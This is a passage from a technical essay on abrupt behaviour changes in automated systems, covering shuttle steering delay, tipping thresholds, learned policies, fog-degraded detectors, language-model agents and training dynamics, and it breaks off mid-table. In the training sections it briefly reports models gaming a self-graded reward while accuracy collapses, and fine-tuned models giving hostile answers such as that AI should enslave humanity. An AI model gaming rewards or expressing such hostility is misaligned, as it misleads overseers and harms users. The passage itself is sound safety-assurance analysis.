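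For example, suppose the shuttle corrects its position in the lane at a rate of 5 per second, and its cameras lose the lane markings when it is 30 centimetres off centre. At roadworks, it can follow a lane that shifts sideways at up to 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 metres per second. This assumes that the steering corrects just as strongly at 30 centimetres as near the centre. In the equation with *L*, the pull back to the valley weakens with distance, so using the full distance to the hilltop as the radius would give a limit of 4*m*, four times the true one.

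### A single shock

One sudden push can carry the state past the hilltop. In the first table, the push has to be larger than 1 at *r* = 0, but a push of 0.11 is enough at *r* = −0.38. The shuttle that began to weave after hitting a pothole tipped this way.

*Shock-induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system* (Sreelatha, Radhakrishnan and Sujith, 2026) reports the first experimental demonstration of this kind of tipping. The researchers blew air through a metre-long tube past an electrically heated grid. Heat and sound can reinforce each other in such a tube until it howls, as happens in some rocket engines and gas turbines. When they slowly raised the grid voltage, the howl began at 2.26 volts, but when they lowered it, the howl stopped only at 2.08 volts. Between these voltages, the tube could be either quiet or loud.

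They then raised the voltage to 2.16 volts in two ways. A slow rise of 3 millivolts per second left the tube quiet in all ten trials. A jump from 0.50 to 2.16 volts within 0.3 milliseconds made it howl in all ten, and the pressure swings grew from 4 to 300 pascals. The final voltage was below the threshold at which a slow rise makes the tube howl. A safety case with only the slow test would have had ten passes out of ten at that voltage.

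When a system has many state variables, the direction of a shock matters as well as its size. Halekotte and Feudel define the minimal fatal shock as the smallest shock that takes a system out of its safe region. Their program tries random shocks until it finds a fatal one, then adjusts its direction and shrinks it for as long as it remains fatal. They applied it to 59 networks of plants and pollinators and to a model of Great Britain's power grid. In both kinds of network, thin branches attached to the rest by a single link were the most vulnerable. The search can end at a shock that is only the smallest in its neighbourhood, so they repeat it many times and keep the smallest result, though a smaller fatal shock may still exist.

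### Delay in a control loop

Steering, braking and balancing all use feedback. A controller measures an error and corrects it, but the correction always arrives a little late. In the simplest model, *x* is the shuttle's distance from the centre of its lane, *k* is the strength of the correction (the gain), and *T* is the delay:

d*x*/d*t* = −*k* *x*(*t* − *T*).

*Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) gives the known results for *k* = 1, and rescaling time extends them to any gain. If *kT* is at most 1/e (about 0.37), the shuttle can return to the centre without overshooting. Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), it swings from side to side but the swings die out, and above π/2 the swings grow.

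With a gain of 5 per second, the loop becomes unstable at a delay of about 0.31 seconds, close to the 0.30 at which the shuttle began to weave. At 0.20 seconds, each full swing is 22% as wide as the one before, and the shuttle seems stable. This rises to 88% at 0.30 seconds and 115% at 0.33 seconds. At the threshold, the correction arrives a quarter of a swing late. The shuttle is still carrying out the command for its furthest point out when it crosses the centre line, so it swings just as far to the other side.

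The shuttle's hysteresis comes from the limited speed of its steering motor. This equation alone does not produce hysteresis, because the swings die out as soon as the delay falls below the threshold.

Engineers can move the threshold. Halving the gain doubles the delay the loop tolerates, but slows corrections. Werner, Heintzenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Drifting in the Future*, kept a production sports car in a controlled drift by predicting the effect of the delay, although its actuators responded more than 250 milliseconds late. If an error grows by itself at a rate *ρ*, however, simple proportional feedback fails at any gain once the delay reaches 1/*ρ*, as *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) proves. For an error that grows at a rate of 4 per second, that delay is a quarter of a second.

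Experiments on complete driving systems have had more mixed results. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, ran 180 simulated drives at 30 km/h with a camera-based lane keeper that had no learned parts. All drives finished the route when the video was delayed by 150 milliseconds, but fewer than half did at 225. In *SWIFT* (2026), a learned driver's score fell from 75.6 at a delay of 100 milliseconds to 50.2 at 500 and 11.3 at 1,000, but these points are too far apart to show whether the decline was sudden. In *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026), a miniature vehicle steered by a neural network drove gradually worse as the delay rose to 300 milliseconds, but never left its simulated track.

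The delay threshold depends on the speed, the gain and the vehicle, so engineers have to measure it for each combination rather than assume that every learned driver has a cliff at a few hundred milliseconds. They also have to consider how delays vary. The miniature vehicle's developers warn that a constant delay is different from one that comes in bursts, and *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) argues that rare long delays often matter more for stability than the average delay.

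### Crossing a threshold without tipping

A system can cross a threshold briefly and still recover, because it takes time to leave its old state. Just past *r* = −0.385 the normal valley is gone, but the ground where it was is almost flat, so *x* moves away slowly at first. If *r* comes back across the threshold soon enough, *x* returns to its normal state.

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derived a rule for such a safe overshoot of a fold. The system does not tip if

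*d* *R* *t*² ≤ 16,

where *R* is the greatest distance past the threshold and *t* is the time spent past it. The number *d* is the square of the recovery rate divided by the distance to the threshold, measured just before the threshold. For the equation with *r*, *d* is about 6.9, so *Rt*² must not exceed about 2.3. If *r* goes 0.01 past the threshold, it can stay there for about 15 units of time. If it goes 0.04 past, it can stay for about 8. In a simple model of the Indian monsoon, where the threshold is a reflectivity of about 0.53, an excess of 0.005 was safe for about 30 years and an excess of 0.02 for about 15.

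Engineers who know where the threshold is can estimate *d* without crossing it. At *r* = −0.30, the table gives 0.86² / 0.085, or about 8.7. This is higher than the true value, so it allows less time than is available. The error is in this direction for this equation, but not for every system.

The rule assumes that conditions change slowly and smoothly, and that the overshoot is shallow. Enache, Kozak and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations*, found that for deeper overshoots the safe time shrinks faster than the rule predicts. Noise can tip the system even if it never reaches the threshold. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) extends the rule to a slow system that drives a fast one, but does not account for noise.

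A system can tip because someone reverses a change in conditions too fast for it to follow, so the fastest return is not always the best response. Ritchie and colleagues describe this as return tipping in their 2023 review. In one of their examples, a slow reversal and a very fast one were both safe, but a reversal at a speed in between tipped the system. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) concludes that when conditions change rapidly, predicting the outcome requires knowing how they will develop, as well as the present state and trend.

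The rule does not apply directly to the shuttle, because its weave starts as a growing swing, not at a fold. Using the loop equation instead, we can estimate that swings grow by about 11% per second at a delay of 0.33 seconds, so a ten-second spike to that delay would turn a 10-centimetre swing into a 29-centimetre one. Once the delay returns to normal, the shuttle settles if the motor can keep up with swings of that size; otherwise the weave may continue.

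### What an assurer can hope for

When a condition drifts slowly towards a threshold, an assurer may get a warning from two sources. The condition itself may be measurable, as steering delay is, and the system's recovery rate falls as the threshold approaches. Both warnings require the drift to be slow compared with the recovery. Much of the fall in recovery rate also comes close to the threshold. At *r* = −0.30, the system has covered 78% of the distance to the threshold and still recovers at 43% of its original rate.

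Noise-induced tipping gives no such warning of when it will happen, and Ashwin and colleagues call it intrinsically unpredictable. An assurer may still be able to bound its probability. In the example with an average wait of 62 days, the chance of a transition during a one-hour trip is about 1 in 1,500. Such a figure should come with the range of conditions in which it holds, because a modest change in the barrier or the noise can make it wrong by a factor of a thousand.

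When a system can tip because conditions change too fast, the safety case can limit the speed of change, or the total change if the speed is unknown. An ODD that permits both dry roads and heavy rain does not address a cloudburst that turns one into the other within seconds. Ashwin and colleagues expect warning methods for ordinary thresholds to work in the simplest cases, where conditions change at a steady speed, but not in general.

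An assurer can look for the smallest shock that tips the system and argue that larger ones are rare. A search like Halekotte and Feudel's can prove that a weakness exists, but it cannot rule out a smaller shock that would also tip the system. Larger shocks leave no time for a warning, so safety depends on a fallback that works from the mode the system has tipped into. For example, a shuttle that starts weaving after hitting a pothole has to be able to brake to a halt while it is still weaving.

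## Why a fixed learned policy can change behaviour abruptly

A policy is the function that turns a system's observations into actions. Developers usually freeze a learned policy's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, before release. Updating the weights can cause abrupt changes in behaviour, but these can also happen while the weights are fixed, because a slightly different input can lead to a very different action, or because the policy and its surroundings form a loop with more than one stable behaviour. The evidence comes from proofs, simulators and laboratory experiments, not from deployed vehicles.

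### Two actions of nearly equal value

Many policies trained by reinforcement learning estimate the total reward to expect after each available action, called the action's value, and take the action with the highest value. Suppose the shuttle is behind a parked van and can either wait or overtake. Waiting has a value of 6. Overtaking has a value of 5, plus 0.02 for every metre of clear road in the oncoming lane. With 49 metres clear, the value of overtaking is 5.98 and the shuttle waits. With 51 metres clear, it is 6.02 and the shuttle pulls out into the oncoming lane. A change of less than 1% in the value of overtaking is enough to switch the shuttle from waiting to overtaking.

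*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses this selection step mathematically, for changes in the training reward rather than the input. Xu assumes that the states and actions form compact sets (any finite set is compact), that the probabilities of what happens next vary continuously, and that each step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by a factor *γ* below 1. The values then change smoothly with the reward, by at most *r*/(1 − *γ*) if no reward changes by more than *r*.

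The best policy varies continuously with the reward if every state has a single best action, both for the present reward and for all rewards close to it. If a finite number of actions tie for best in some state, the policy jumps. To prove this, Xu raises the value of one of the tied actions by a small amount *ε* and works backwards to a reward that would produce these values. That reward differs from the original by at most (1 + *γ*)*ε*, where *γ* is the discount factor, so an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the action.

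Exact ties are rare, but a small change in rewards can also reverse a near-tie. By Xu's bound on the values, an action that leads the second-best by *δ* is certain to stay the best only if every reward changes by less than *δ*(1 − *γ*)/2. For the shuttle's lead of 0.02 and a *γ* of 0.99, that limit is 0.0001.

Xu's theorems describe systems that developers retrain with a slightly different reward. Xu applies them to language models, not vehicles, and supports them with controlled experiments on training with several rewards at once. The theorems are only an analogy for a frozen policy, but abrupt changes have the same cause in both cases: the values change continuously, while the option with the highest value can switch abruptly.

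Xu also proves that the jump disappears if training rewards some randomness in the choice of action. In one common scheme, the shuttle would overtake with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*/*τ*)), where *d* is the lead of overtaking over waiting and *τ* sets the amount of randomness. With *τ* = 0.1, the probability rises from 45% at 49 metres to 55% at 51 metres. The change is gradual, but the shuttle now chooses almost at random at both distances, which would be hard to defend in a safety case.

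### Passing an obstacle on either side

In many steering policies, a neural network outputs a steering angle that varies continuously with the input, rather than comparing a list of actions. This avoids the jump in behaviour but can cause a collision.

Suppose a crate lies in the middle of the road. A shuttle that starts one metre left of centre passes it on the left, and one that starts one metre right of centre passes it on the right. If the policy and the vehicle's response are both continuous, the shuttle's sideways position as it draws level with the crate is a continuous function of its starting position. Some start between those two must therefore take the shuttle into the middle of the crate. A range of starts around that one also ends in a collision, because the crate has width.

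In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Zou, Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this argument for systems that must reach a goal within a fixed time. A continuous policy can be safe if it always passes the obstacle on the same side, but its routes from some starting points are then longer than necessary. If the possible starting points surround the obstacle, no continuous policy can be both safe and certain to reach the goal. The proof does not cover a vehicle that stops short of the goal, so a separate braking rule could still prevent a collision.

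They then tested this in simulation with a car that started 1 centimetre to the left of the centre line, exactly on it, or 1 centimetre to the right. A standard continuous policy drove almost straight ahead near the centre and broke the safety limit. Their alternative policy holds several candidate manoeuvres and uses the one with the highest weight, so its steering can jump from left to right. This policy avoided the obstacle from all three positions. They also ran both types of policy on a mobile robot travelling at 0.3 metres per second towards a square obstacle. The robot got past from every starting position with the alternative policy, but with the continuous policy it got past only when it started from the side and collided when it started from the centre.

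The continuous policy had looked safe in routine evaluations from random starts during training, because so few starts were dangerous. If the dangerous strip is 1 centimetre wide in a 3-metre lane and starts are spread evenly, 1 start in 300 leads to a collision, and a test of 100 random starts has a 72% chance of producing no collisions. More training can make the network's response steeper and the strip narrower, but the strip never disappears as long as the network is continuous and uses both sides.

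If a policy jumps between steering left and steering right at the centre line, a position estimate that fluctuates around that line can make the steering command switch back and forth. An engineer can prevent this by deliberately adding hysteresis, so that the vehicle keeps to one side once it has started towards it.

### A cut-off on a sliding score

A detector typically gives each possible object a confidence score and reports the object only if the score exceeds a cut-off. Suppose the scores for real pedestrians follow a bell curve with an average of 0.62 and a standard deviation (spread) of 0.05, and the cut-off is 0.5. The detector then misses 0.8% of pedestrians. If fog lowers the average score to 0.52, it misses 34%, and if the average falls to 0.45, it misses 84%. A drop of about a quarter in the average score has multiplied the miss rate by about 100.

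The steepness depends on the spread. With a spread of 0.15 instead of 0.05, the same three averages give miss rates of 21%, 45% and 63%, so the miss rate rises much more gradually but starts much higher. A detector that scores clear-weather images very consistently can therefore have both an excellent test record and a sharp threshold.

Using several frames delays the failure but makes it more abrupt. If the shuttle needs only one detection in ten frames, and misses in different frames are independent, the chance of missing a pedestrian in all ten is negligible at an average of 0.62 and about 1 in 40,000 at 0.52, but 18% at 0.45. In real fog the misses are not independent, so the protection at 0.52 is weaker than this.

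Fog weakens sensor signals smoothly as it thickens. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) simulated 666 driving scenes, each in clear air and at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. Its camera model multiplies an object's contrast by *e*^(−*βd*), where *d* is the object's distance and *β* is the fog density. At the shuttle's detection range of 20 metres, this leaves 70%, 55% and 30% of the contrast. A laser scanner's light crosses the fog twice, so its returns fall to 49%, 30% and 9%. The scanner also has its own threshold. When the light scattered back by the droplets is stronger than the weakened return from the object, the scanner records a false point closer to the vehicle instead of the object.

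Panwar and colleagues found that adding radar improved detection at every fog density. They left the radar data free of fog effects, reasoning that a radar wavelength of 4 millimetres is far longer than the width of a droplet, so the benefit depends partly on the assumption that fog does not affect radar. Their data cover vehicles but not pedestrians.

Researchers have to test many fog levels to see the shape of the decline. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added ten levels of synthetic fog to real video of drones in the sky. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how many objects a detector finds, how accurately it places them and how many false alarms it raises. The score of a detector trained on clear images fell by 96% between clear air and the thickest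 fog, with most of the loss in light to moderate fog. The main causes were falling confidence and missed drones. In one example frame, the detector found the drone at the two lightest fog levels, with decreasing confidence, and missed it at every thicker level.

This resembles the bell-curve example, with two reservations. The lightest fog tested was already half as dense as the fog that caused most of the loss in performance, so any flat stretch before the drop would lie in the untested range between clear air and the lightest fog. The synthetic fog was also thickest at the centre of the image, where most of the drones were, which may have exaggerated the drop. But mean average precision combines many cut-offs, so a system with a single cut-off could fail more suddenly than the score falls.

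Adding foggy images to the detector's training data raised its score at every fog level, by up to 0.32, but lowered its score in clear air by 9%. This moved the threshold towards denser fog but did not remove it.

Comparing a few weather types can show that a detector's performance drops, but not whether it drops gradually or at a threshold. For example, *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compares one detector in clear weather, fog, rain and darkness. The detector found fewer objects in fog than in clear weather and fewer still in rain, and its results were least stable at night.

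A detection cut-off has no hysteresis of its own. When the fog lifts, the scores rise and the detector works again, but a vehicle that braked or swerved in the meantime may be in a different situation.

### Several stable behaviours in one loop

A policy's actions change what it observes next, and this feedback can create extra stable behaviours, like the second valley in the equation with *r*. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, searched for such behaviours in controllers meant to swing up and balance a simulated pendulum. Their computer-assisted proofs showed that some controllers have stable cycles, in which the pendulum swings forever and never settles upright.

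One of these controllers was a short published formula. Its average score was −150, where 0 is perfect, in the simulator its developers had used. When Cyranka and colleagues changed only the numerical method that advances the simulated physics, the score fell to −703, because the pendulum now ended up in a cycle from some starting positions. A deep neural network scored −149 and −138 in the same two simulators. The researchers found no stable cycles for the network on the pendulum task, though it still performed badly from some starting positions. On a harder task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, they proved that the network had cycles, but these were small swings near the upright position.

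The simple formulas had more and worse cycles than the large network. That is awkward for safety engineers, who often prefer a short formula because they can read and check it.

In *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, Nasir and Zenati (2025) looked for unwanted resting places by simulating many runs and recording where they ended. Their score divides the concentration of runs that end in unwanted places by the concentration at the goal. It was zero for a pendulum policy and for a policy that drives a car out of a valley, but 3.9 for a publicly available lunar-landing policy. None of the runs they restarted from the landing policy's unwanted places reached the goal. Nasir and Zenati call this policy demonstrably unsafe, a stronger claim than their test supports, because they varied only the lander's position, with its speed and tilt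 set to zero, and the lander has eight state variables.

They also calculated a guarantee for the successful pendulum policy. It ensures that two runs end within 0.05 of each other only if their initial difference is smaller than 0.00000003. The policy may well tolerate far larger disturbances, but the proof does not cover them.

Even without a second resting place, a loop can amplify tiny differences. The usual measure of this is the Lyapunov exponent *λ*. Over *t* steps, a small difference between two runs changes by a factor of roughly *e*^(*λt*), so it grows if *λ* is positive and shrinks if *λ* is negative. A system is chaotic if such differences grow but the system stays within a limited region. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers with three common methods on seven simulated tasks. Without any control, the exponents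 were zero. On the walking and running tasks, all three methods produced positive exponents. In one example, a 0.0005-degree difference in the angle of a walker's torso led to clearly different movements after about 50 steps.

In *GIFT*, a later paper, Young and Pugeault (2026) measured an exponent of 0.19 for a simulated humanoid that had learned to walk. At that rate a small difference doubles about every 3.6 steps and grows ten-thousandfold in 48 steps. In one run the humanoid fell over. They attribute the instability to the reward, which depended only on the height, angle and speed of the torso and left the other joints free. They then trained the controller further to follow its own best run, which reduced the exponent to 0.003 and kept the humanoid upright from the same start. But for a walker trained with a different method, the exponent rose slightly after the extra training, from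 0.046 to 0.053.

A chaotic walker can keep walking for a long time, so chaos is not in itself a mode transition. But chaos means that a difference too small to measure can determine whether the robot keeps walking or falls. A tester who repeats a run "from the same position" in practice starts from a slightly different one, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

Experiments on physical hardware are scarcer. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports five laboratory pendulum runs of a controller trained with a simplified linear model. In three runs the controller failed to keep the pendulum upright, and in the other two the cart and pendulum oscillated rapidly. In one run the pendulum seemed well balanced for 15 seconds. The cart then moved further and further from the centre and ran off the track after almost 30 seconds, so a ten-second test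 would not have revealed the failure.

A cycle is not necessarily a fault, since walking is a cycle. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) proves that a policy's internal memory settles into a single cycle from any starting point if the inputs repeat regularly and the effect of the memory's past states gradually fades. The proof assumes regular inputs, but in operation the inputs depend on the policy's own actions. The complete loop of policy and environment could therefore still have several cycles, and a shock could move it from a useful one to a harmful one.

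### Language-model agents that lose track

A language-model agent carries out a task by repeatedly choosing an action, reading the result and updating its notes. Its weights stay fixed, but each action depends on the notes, which change. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) tested whether such agents fail gradually or suddenly as tasks become more complex.

The researchers built three simulators, in which an agent moves objects between rooms and containers, finds its way through locked doors, or runs software tools in the right order. They varied state size, the number of things the agent has to track, between 5, 10, 20 and 40. They also varied state dependency, the number of conditions that link these things, between 1, 2, 4 and 6. One such condition is that a door opens only with a certain key. They ran 100 tasks of up to 40 steps for each of the 16 combinations.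 The main model was Claude Haiku 4.5.

In the object-moving puzzle, the agent always succeeded at state size 5 and never at 20 or above. At 10, its success fell as dependency increased. In the navigation task both quantities mattered, and in the tool task success collapsed earlier. A finer scan of the puzzle, at the lowest dependency, placed the threshold for each model:

| Model | State size at which success collapsed |
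|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.9 |

Song and Cai conclude that stronger models reach the threshold later but still have one. Their numbers fit this poorly, since GPT-4o mini, the smaller version of GPT-4o, reached it later than GPT-4o. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the numbers are a poor guide to newer agents.

Song and Cai could compare the agent's notes with the true state because the simulator records that state at every step. They examined failed runs near the threshold, with 61 to 88 runs for each combination of task and model. In 71% to 78% of them, the notes became mostly wrong before the agent attempted its first impossible action, typically two steps earlier. In most of the others, both happened at the same step, and the action came first in at most 3%. In the puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5's notes matched the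 true state 84% of the time three steps before the first impossible action, and 39% of the time at the step when it occurred.

This order of events suggests that checking the agent's notes could provide a warning. But Song and Cai looked only at failed runs, so it is unclear how often the notes also go wrong in successful runs, where a check would raise false alarms. Outside a simulator, there is often no complete record of the true state to compare the notes with.

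It is less certain that the collapse is a real threshold, because a modest decline in reliability per step can also cause a steep fall in success over a long task. If a task needs 40 correct steps in a row, an agent that gets 99% of steps right succeeds 67% of the time, compared with 13% at 95% and 1.5% at 90%. Song and Cai argue instead that errors building up step by step would produce a gradual decline. They chose the puzzle for their main tests partly because a pilot study had shown a sharp drop there, while the other two tasks had not met their criteria. The steep fall in success is real in these simulators, but it does not prove that the agent's memory has a fixed capacity.

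Song and Cai did not test whether an agent recovers when the task becomes easier again. An agent with wrong notes may keep acting on them after the load has fallen, just as the shuttle kept weaving after its steering delay had improved. Someone would then also have to correct the notes.

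## Abrupt change through training and updates

Developers rarely leave a learned component unchanged. The shuttle's operator may train the steering controller on a year of street recordings, or fine-tune the pedestrian detector by training it a little further on a small, specialised set of examples, such as foggy images. A supplier may replace a component with a new version, and some systems adjust their own weights while they operate. Even with fixed weights, behaviour can change abruptly when the input or the surroundings change. An update can also change behaviour on inputs that the old version handled well.

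### A policy that switches strategy during training

Further training can replace a policy's strategy with a different one instead of refining it. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in a neural network trained to move a simulated mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The mouse earned a reward only when it reached the cheese, and each extra step multiplied the reward by a factor *γ*.

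The experiment varied two parameters. One was *γ*, which determines how much a detour reduces the reward. Ten extra steps reduce it by 26% at *γ* = 0.97 and by 10% at 0.99. The other was *α*, the share of training episodes in which the cheese could be in any cell. In the rest, it was in the top-left corner. For each of 12 combinations of *γ* and *α*, 14 or 15 networks were trained.

The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so the researchers could calculate each policy's regret exactly. Regret is the gap between a policy's expected reward and the best possible reward. They also estimated each policy's complexity using the local learning coefficient, which is low when many nearby settings of the weights perform almost equally well.

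In a typical run, the mouse at first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left corner and collected the cheese only if the cheese was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Regret stayed nearly constant for long stretches, then fell quickly as the mouse switched strategy, while the complexity estimate rose. Across 25 networks trained with *α* = 0.6 and *γ* = 0.98, the average complexity estimates for the three strategies were 28, 126 and 329.

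A tester who always put the cheese in the corner would find the second and third strategies equally good. Elliott and colleagues point out that if they had stopped their example run at checkpoint 2,000, the mouse would still have sought the corner. Developers cannot count on seeing the middle strategy as a warning, because the networks skipped it when *γ* was 0.99 and *α* was 0.6 or 0.7.

The researchers explain the switches as a trade-off between performance and simplicity. They analyse an idealised learner that weighs all possible policies against its experience. Under certain technical conditions, this learner favours the policy with the lowest value of approximately

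*n* × regret + *K* ln *n*,

where *n* is the number of episodes and *K* is the complexity. Suppose two strategies have complexities of 28 and 126, and the simpler one has 0.1 more regret. The totals are equal at about 8,900 episodes. At 8,000 episodes the learner favours the simpler strategy by odds of more than 10³⁰ to 1, and at 9,800 it favours the better one by similar odds. Ordinary training does not work like this learner, and the exact relation between the two is an open question, so the formula cannot tell a developer when a real policy will switch.

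### Collapse when a model grades itself

Training can also make a model abruptly worse while the developer's measure of success improves. Developers of language models often lack reference answers for training problems. One workaround is to sample several answers from the model, treat the most common one as correct and reward the samples that agree with it. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) studies why this often helps at first before performance collapses. In the worst case, the model gives the same answer to every problem. An earlier study that Ding cites found that training was stable with up to 128 problems, but that models consistently gamed the reward with 512 or more.

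Ding's simplified model has *N* problems with two possible answers each, and takes three samples per problem. If the model gives one answer with probability *p*, the average training push towards that answer is

*F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

The push is zero at 50%, peaks at 0.096 when *p* is about 79%, and then declines. Training therefore makes the model more confident in whatever it already prefers. The problems also share a parameter that moves all their answers in the same direction, as a general bias toward "yes" would. Training amplifies any small shared bias while the model is less than 79% sure of its answers, and shrinks it once the model is surer than that.

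Two processes therefore compete. Each problem's own parameters receive only 1/*N* of the training signal, so with more problems the model stays undecided for longer. The shared parameter receives the signal from all of them, so its bias grows at the same speed however many there are. By the time the model has made up its mind, the bias has grown by a factor of *e*^*Λ*, with

*Λ* = *c*² *N* ln(0.096 / *F*₀),

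where *c* is the strength of the shared parameter and *F*₀ is the push at the start. In simulations, collapse became as likely as not at a *Λ* of about 2.6, which corresponds to roughly 13-fold growth. Twelve series of simulations with different settings gave values from 2.1 to 3.6. For *c* = 0.1 and a model that starts out 62% sure, 2.6 corresponds to about 510 problems, and the simulated threshold was 536.

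When a run collapsed, the self-assessed reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the level of guessing. The reward also rose in healthy runs, so it could not be used to detect the failure. Near the threshold, at 584 problems, some runs with identical settings collapsed and others did not, depending only on which samples the model drew. The first 100 or so of 300 passes through the data decided the outcome. A developer who repeats a successful recipe near such a threshold may get a failed model, so test results from one training run are weak evidence about the next.

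Ding then tested a small neural network that compared the sums of two sets of three digits. A version built to have no shared direction never collapsed, and adding a shared bias brought the collapse back. The best predictor of collapse based on the network before reward training was right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, and one network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. A bonus for giving both answers equally often kept the network from repeating one answer, but accuracy still fell to chance. Ding did not test any pretrained language models, so the figure of 2.6 describes the simplified model, and developers cannot rely on it as a limit.

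### The dispute over sudden gains

Researchers disagree about how often sudden changes in ability are real. Some abilities seem to be absent in small language models and appear abruptly in larger ones, which researchers call emergence. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jumps usually come from all-or-nothing scoring.

If a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right independently with probability *p*, the chance that the whole sum is correct is *p*⁵, and the average number of wrong digits is 5(1 − *p*).

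| Chance of getting a digit right | Fully correct answers | Average wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 98% | 90% | 0.1 |

The gain appears sudden in the middle column but steady in the last one. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern when they tested the GPT-3 family on arithmetic problems. With more test questions, even the small models that had seemed incapable scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed cases of emergence.

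Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and 37 is no use. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) adds that many real tasks, like the agent puzzles, succeed only if every step does, so the jump in success is real.

Harm is often all-or-nothing in the same way. The shuttle's stopping distance may shrink smoothly from one software version to the next, but the shuttle either hits the pedestrian or does not. A smooth measure is still useful because it shows how much margin is left. Engineers know the distance at which the cameras detect a person, so they can use the stopping distance to predict whether the shuttle will stop in time.

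It is harder to say whether a smooth measure can predict a jump in a task that nobody knows how to break into steps. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it could, and also pointed to a transliteration task on which even a smooth measure changed abruptly. A forum reply to *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* similarly argues that nobody can tell from a predictable error curve at what point a model could help to develop a new pathogen.

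Later work has found some jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, using smooth measures as well as accuracy. Scores on all these measures improved sharply once a model's loss (its general prediction error) fell below a certain value. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model of 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, letter by letter. Average word length and several vocabulary statistics shifted together early in training, while the loss curve stayed smooth. But some of these measures count whole correct words, so Schaeffer's objection may still apply to them.

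*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains how a smooth loss curve can hide a jump. The loss is an average over many abilities, and if they appear at different times, the average can fall steadily even if each appears abruptly. It recommends measuring each important ability separately at every checkpoint and comparing training runs with different random seeds. To support a claim that a jump is real, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing exact-match scores with continuous ones where possible, separating easy tasks from hard ones and varying the wording of the questions.

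### Narrow training with broad effects

A small update can change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code. According to a Japanese summary in Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to coding, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers, and testing only the fine-tuned model's coding would have missed them.

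Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, examined how sudden and reversible such changes are. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and repeated this in the opposite order. At regular intervals they asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model grade the answers.

Harmful answers jumped soon after training on risky advice began. Training on as few as 40 examples of safe advice removed most of them, and a second round of risky advice then had little effect. This looked like hysteresis, as if the model had become resistant. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the quick recovery largely disappeared and the second round of risky advice worked again.

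Rao and colleagues also looked for a warning sign inside the model. Earlier work had reported that the weights abruptly change direction during training at about the time the behaviour changes. They saw such a turn in the first round but not in later ones, and it did not consistently match the model's behaviour. StrongReject, a standard test made up of harmful requests, gave no strong signal either, because the model mainly misbehaved on harmless questions.

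These results concern language models, but a similar loss can occur in perception models. The drone detector trained on foggy images, for example, became less accurate in clear air. Developers therefore need to test an updated component on everything the safety case relies on, as well as on what the update was meant to improve.

### A safer controller in a less safe vehicle

An update can improve a component in every test of that component and still make the vehicle more dangerous. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) demonstrated this in the CARLA driving simulator. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning drove the car. A separate monitor without learned parts tracked obstacles with a laser scanner and could brake in an emergency.

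The researchers saved the controller at five points in its training, C1 to C5. They drove each version through the same 2,400 scenarios, with four levels of traffic, until the car crashed or arrived. Then they replayed every run with the monitor switched on and allowed it to brake during the last two seconds before a crash. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented.

This table compares C2 and C5 with twice the normal number of vehicles on the road:

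| Per 100 km | C2 | C5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes without the monitor | 69 | 51 | −26% |
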